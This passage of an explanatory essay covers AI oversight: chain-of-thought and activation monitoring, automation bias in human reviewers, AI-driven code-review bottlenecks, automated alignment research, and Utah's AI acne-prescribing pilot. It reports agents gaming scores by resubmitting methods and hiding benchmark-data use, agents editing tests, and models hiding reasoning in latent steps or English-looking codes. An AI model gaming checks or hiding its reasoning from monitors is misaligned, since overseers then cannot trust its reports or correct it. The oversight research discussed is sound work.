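The disadvantage of NLS depth is that it doesn't account for what ordinary training does to the text. A model whose chain of thought has turned into gibberish gets the same NLS depth as one that writes clear English. NLS depth also doesn't show whether a chain of thought is faithful, or how much of the available depth a model has learned to use. And it might not change if models that are already deeply recurrent began sending each other vectors instead of text, a tran­sition that worries Redwood Research.

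For these reasons, Redwood Research wants companies to report NLS depth alongside direct tests of monitorability. For models with secret designs, it suggests giving the depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. Pachocki's statement made a similar comparison, but with GPT-4, whose design is not public.

### Reading the activations

Researchers can also examine a model's internal vectors, or activations, instead of its text. They can record the activations while the model behaves well and while it misbehaves, train a simple predictor to tell the two apart, and run it on new cases. Activations exist even when a model answers directly, so this approach doesn't require written reasoning.

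In Pramono and colleagues' video tests, for example, such predictors could often detect that a question had no answer, even though the model's responses rarely indicated this. Pachocki hopes to combine activation monitoring with chain-of-thought monitoring, and OpenAI is investigating both.

An activation monitor looks only for the property it was trained to detect, and it may have instead learned something that accompanied that property in the training examples, such as the topic of the conversation. A chain of thought, by contrast, can reveal a plan that nobody thought to look for, in words an investigator can quote. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reading a network's internals needed further breakthroughs before it could be a reliable, practical way to oversee agents.

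In a newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, one model describes the activations in ordinary language and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured much of the information. But the two models could also develop a code that reads like English and means something else. Under Redwood Research's rule, such descriptions therefore do not count as readable if training has strongly optimised them to carry information about the activations.

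### Slow reasoning without readable steps

An ordinary transformer has to write more text to take more reasoning steps, so an overseer can read its slow reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, monitors generally did better when chains of thought were longer, which fits this pattern. With recurrent depth or continuous latent reasoning, a model could work through many steps before answering and leave an overseer no more to read than a direct answer would.

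Even when a model writes out its reasoning, length is an unreliable guide to how much the text reveals. One line stating that the agent will edit the tests is more useful to an overseer than a page of plausible reasons that omit the patient's opinion. For oversight, being able to read the steps that led to an action matters more than the model's speed. A developer who penalises long chains or loops layers to save computing power also decides how much of the model's reasoning people can check.

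## Dividing work between models and people

Many people who work with language models leave the fast, pattern-based work to the model and do the slow checking themselves. Duncan Davidson, an engineering executive at the software company Webflow, describes this approach in *AI thinks fast, so you should think slow*. Davidson treats whatever a model produces as System 1 output and starts each session with the reminder, "You're the System 2 thinker in this partnership." If the model gives five as the number of columns in a data file that Davidson knows has seven, Davidson corrects it and moves on.

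The rule assumes that models are quick and shallow and that people check carefully. Davidson has some doubts about both assumptions, accepting that models are gaining abilities that resemble System 2, that people are tempted to over-rely on models, and that a confident error can fool even someone who is thinking hard. Davidson still expects the rule to remain useful.

### Models that work slowly

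The assumption about models is out of date. Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November 2026, and agents now spend days on a research problem, repeatedly trying methods and measuring the results. The chess example in Davidson's essay also fits the rule badly. The essay quotes Claude as saying that a chess engine calculates instantly while the grandmaster provides strategic understanding. But an engine calculates by searching through lines of play, and search was the slow part of AlphaZero.

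Models that work for a long time don't necessarily work well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. So people still have plenty to do, but someone who checks only for hasty slips may miss that a model has carefully completed a task nobody asked for.

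### How carefully people check

People tend to accept an automated system's output even when they could tell it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead to an error of omission, when someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, or an error of commission, when someone follows a wrong instruction from the system despite evidence against it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied a similar tendency in people who use chatbots. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In an interview with Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator. Someone with a calculator hands over the arithmetic but stays in charge of the reasoning, whereas someone who surrenders lets the AI make the decision and then regards it as their own.

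Three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials used problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. Participants could consult an AI assistant that had hidden instructions to give the right answer on some trials and a wrong one on others. The researchers chose these trials at random so they could separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the question.

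Participants consulted the assistant on more than half of the trials, according to the newsletter *The AI Mind Trick*. Their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. People accepted the wrong answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to *Cognitive Surrender*, an online summary.

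Although the assistant was wrong about half the time, on these figures access to it raised average accuracy by 0.5 × 25 − 0.5 × 15 = 5 points, so relying on it was not foolish. It would have to be wrong more than about 62% of the time to lower the average. Shaw told PsyPost, for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that AI can improve judgement in many settings and that what matters is knowing when it is doing the thinking for you.

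A later experiment ruled out this excuse by using a model that was usually wrong on the questions, as The Next Web reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

| | Correct answers | Admitted not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 27% | 44% |
| With AI | 9% | 3% |
| With AI and a financial incentive | 16% | 8% |

Some people who would have been right on their own asked the AI and got the question wrong. The incentive helped, but people with both the incentive and AI still did much worse than those without AI. The fall in the last column is just as worrying for anyone relying on human review, because a reviewer who doesn't know the answer can at least pass the case to someone else.

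Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* quotes a report that Shaw and Nave's participants who scored higher on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, consulted the AI less and overruled it more often when it was wrong. Those who trusted AI more were easier to mislead. All of these experiments used short puzzles in which participants had no professional stake, so an accountant checking accounts might do better.

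A human check can barely reduce errors if the reviewer also overrules correct answers. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases and a reviewer catches a fifth of its errors. The error rate falls from 5% to 4%. If the reviewer also wrongly overrules 1% of the right answers, that adds 0.95 percentage points, which brings the error rate back up to 4.95%.

### Review as the bottleneck

Careful reviewers also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

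| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target, but AI may not account for all of the increase in output. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to individual use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it was due to AI.

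The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment, so a smaller share of the work was checked carefully. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

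The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may have been adequate substitutes, or the lost human comments may rarely have prevented the kind of fault that leads developers to revert a change. But developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and He and colleagues point out that their measures miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

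Data from other companies also point to a bottleneck. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, a software analytics company, on more than 10,000 developers. Teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests, but reviews took 91% longer and bugs rose by 9%. Because bugs increased much less than merged pull requests, these figures don't show a collapse in quality either.

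*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

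Code reviewers now use AI themselves, so their checks are less independent than they look. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. This is a sensible way to save time, but if a model misses a fault when it writes the code, a similar model may miss it again when it selects changes for the reviewer to examine.

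### Checks, stakes and familiarity

Neither speed nor slowness tells a manager where a person's attention would do most good. A better starting point is to extend the cost rule for choosing between fast and slow answers. A human check is worthwhile if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *K*

where *e* is how often the model is wrong, *d* is the chance that the person catches an error, *L* is the cost of an error that goes uncaught, and *K* is the cost of the check. (This leaves out the harm from overruling right answers.) Suppose the model is wrong 2% of the time, an uncaught error costs 100 and a check costs 1. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 per case, so the check is worth making. One who catches 20% saves only 0.4, and the company would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

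How easily someone can check a result affects both *d* and *K*. A software test may catch most errors of a certain kind with almost no effort, as a proof checker does for invalid steps in mathematics. The model can then do long, difficult work without a person following each step, though someone still has to make sure the test measures the right thing.

The stakes determine *L*, and they depend largely on whether a decision can be reversed. A software company can undo many bad changes quickly, which makes it easier to justify letting software approve some changes, as the company in the developer study had begun to do. But it can't undo the leak of a customer database. High stakes justify more checking, but they don't make people good at it. In the later chatbot experiment, the financial incentive recovered only part of the accuracy that people had lost. For an irreversible decision, it may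 be safer to have the person reach an answer before seeing the model's.

Familiarity affects both *e* and how well people can estimate it. If a model has handled thousands of similar cases with known outcomes, its record is a reasonable guide to the next one. In the developer study, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. Newer repositories may be more like the code that models learned from, but they also use more modern technology. The figures also measure output rather than errors.

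Familiarity is the hardest of these criteria to apply because an unfamiliar case can look familiar. Several models that had learned the famous Monty Hall problem got the reversed version wrong. A model can't be relied on to detect such cases, so a company that gives it familiar work still needs to check a sample of the cases it classifies as routine.

### Research with and without a score

Two studies from August 2026 show how much checkability matters. Both are about AI safety research and come from Anthropic and its fellows programme.

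Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and inventing facts, in small open models. For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and used the resulting score to choose its next method.

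The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 60% to 80% on an honesty test has closed half of the gap to a perfect score, for a result of 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these results over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't do well by improving on one and neglecting another. Results of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, for example, have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0.

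The best methods reduced all ten failures and worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting an agent from a researcher's idea gave no better results than letting it choose its own direction.

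The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't see a score and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and picking the best of that many favours lucky ones. On three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, though a few rounds of revision might have changed that. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the promising ones. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

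This nearly reverses Davidson's rule, since the agents do the patient trial and error and people decide what counts as success. It also shows why people can't just set a score and rely on it, because agents that optimised a single benchmark found methods that didn't generalise. Monitors also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of benchmark data.

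*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a task that has no such score, choosing the better of two proposals for safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers rated them independently from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt strongly confident and the ratings differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

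The models did well at a job that took many hours and badly at a choice that takes minutes, which is the opposite of what we would expect if machines were suited to fast work and people to slow work. The speed of feedback is a more likely explanation, since the agents could find out within an hour or so whether an idea worked, while nobody can quickly find out which of two research proposals would have been more productive.

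The gap between models and people in TASTE is less certain than the figures suggest. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only about two standard errors above chance. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) that two other new models had scored near chance. Models had improved greatly on other tests by then, so the rerun suggests that general progress doesn't automatically improve this kind of judgement.

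The human figure also depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. Their agreement was about 53% before the discussions, close to chance, and it stayed near chance afterwards for judgements they felt less sure about. When *TASTE* was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one of its authors agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked the proposals over. Nobody carried out the research, so the agreement doesn't show that the researchers were right. The study gives good reason to let several people discuss such a choice, but less reason to trust one person over a model.

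Studies in other fields found a similar contrast between choosing a direction and working out the details. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. Experts judged a selection without knowing who wrote each one, and rated the AI proposals closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst, which fits the familiarity criterion, though experts may also undervalue ideas that are new to them.

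Some judgements about research can be scored. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose experiments compared with human experts. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score on it, despite doing so badly on TASTE. Mowshowitz doubts that the benchmark measures taste rather than experimental design, and suspects that some answers may have leaked. If the result holds up, the model judges research well when a measurement can settle the question, but poorly when only experienced people can.

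### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a trial that divides acne prescribing between a model and a physician. An AI from the company Nolla Health may issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

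The short list of creams and gels mainly limits the harm from a wrong choice. These treatments can irritate the skin, but a patient can usually stop using them without lasting harm, whereas some acne pills can cause severe birth defects. A physician can also check the AI's choice quickly, because there are few alternatives to compare it with. Acne is common, so most cases will be familiar. The list does not help if the AI mistakes another skin condition for acne, much as a model may mistake a reversed Monty Hall problem for the standard one.

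A physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions because little is known yet about the system's error rate. The physician can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, and each decision adds evidence about how often the system is wrong. But 100 cases is a small sample. A system that makes mistakes in 3% of cases has about a 5% chance of making none in 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰).

From the 101st patient to the 500th, the physician still reviews every decision, but only after the AI has made it. That is acceptable only if most errors are reversible, so this stage depends on the short list. It would make no sense for a drug whose first dose could do permanent damage. If there are no mistakes in 500 patients, the error rate is unlikely to be above about 0.6%. Rare harms could still go unnoticed, because a problem that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 500.

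A physician checks only a weekly sample because physicians' time is expensive. The sample can't protect most individual patients, but it can show whether the error rate is rising, for example because the company has changed the model or a different group of patients has started to use it. A larger sample would reveal a rise sooner. If the error rate rose to 1%, a sample of 20 would include a mistake in only about one week in five.

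All these figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake. If the physician sees the AI's choice before approving it, Shaw and Nave's results suggest that some mistakes will pass and the record will understate how often the AI is wrong. Utah could test for this by having the physician choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's recommendation. This would take more of the physician's time, but it would be most useful for the first 100 patients, because the decision to relax later checks depends on what the physician finds in those cases.
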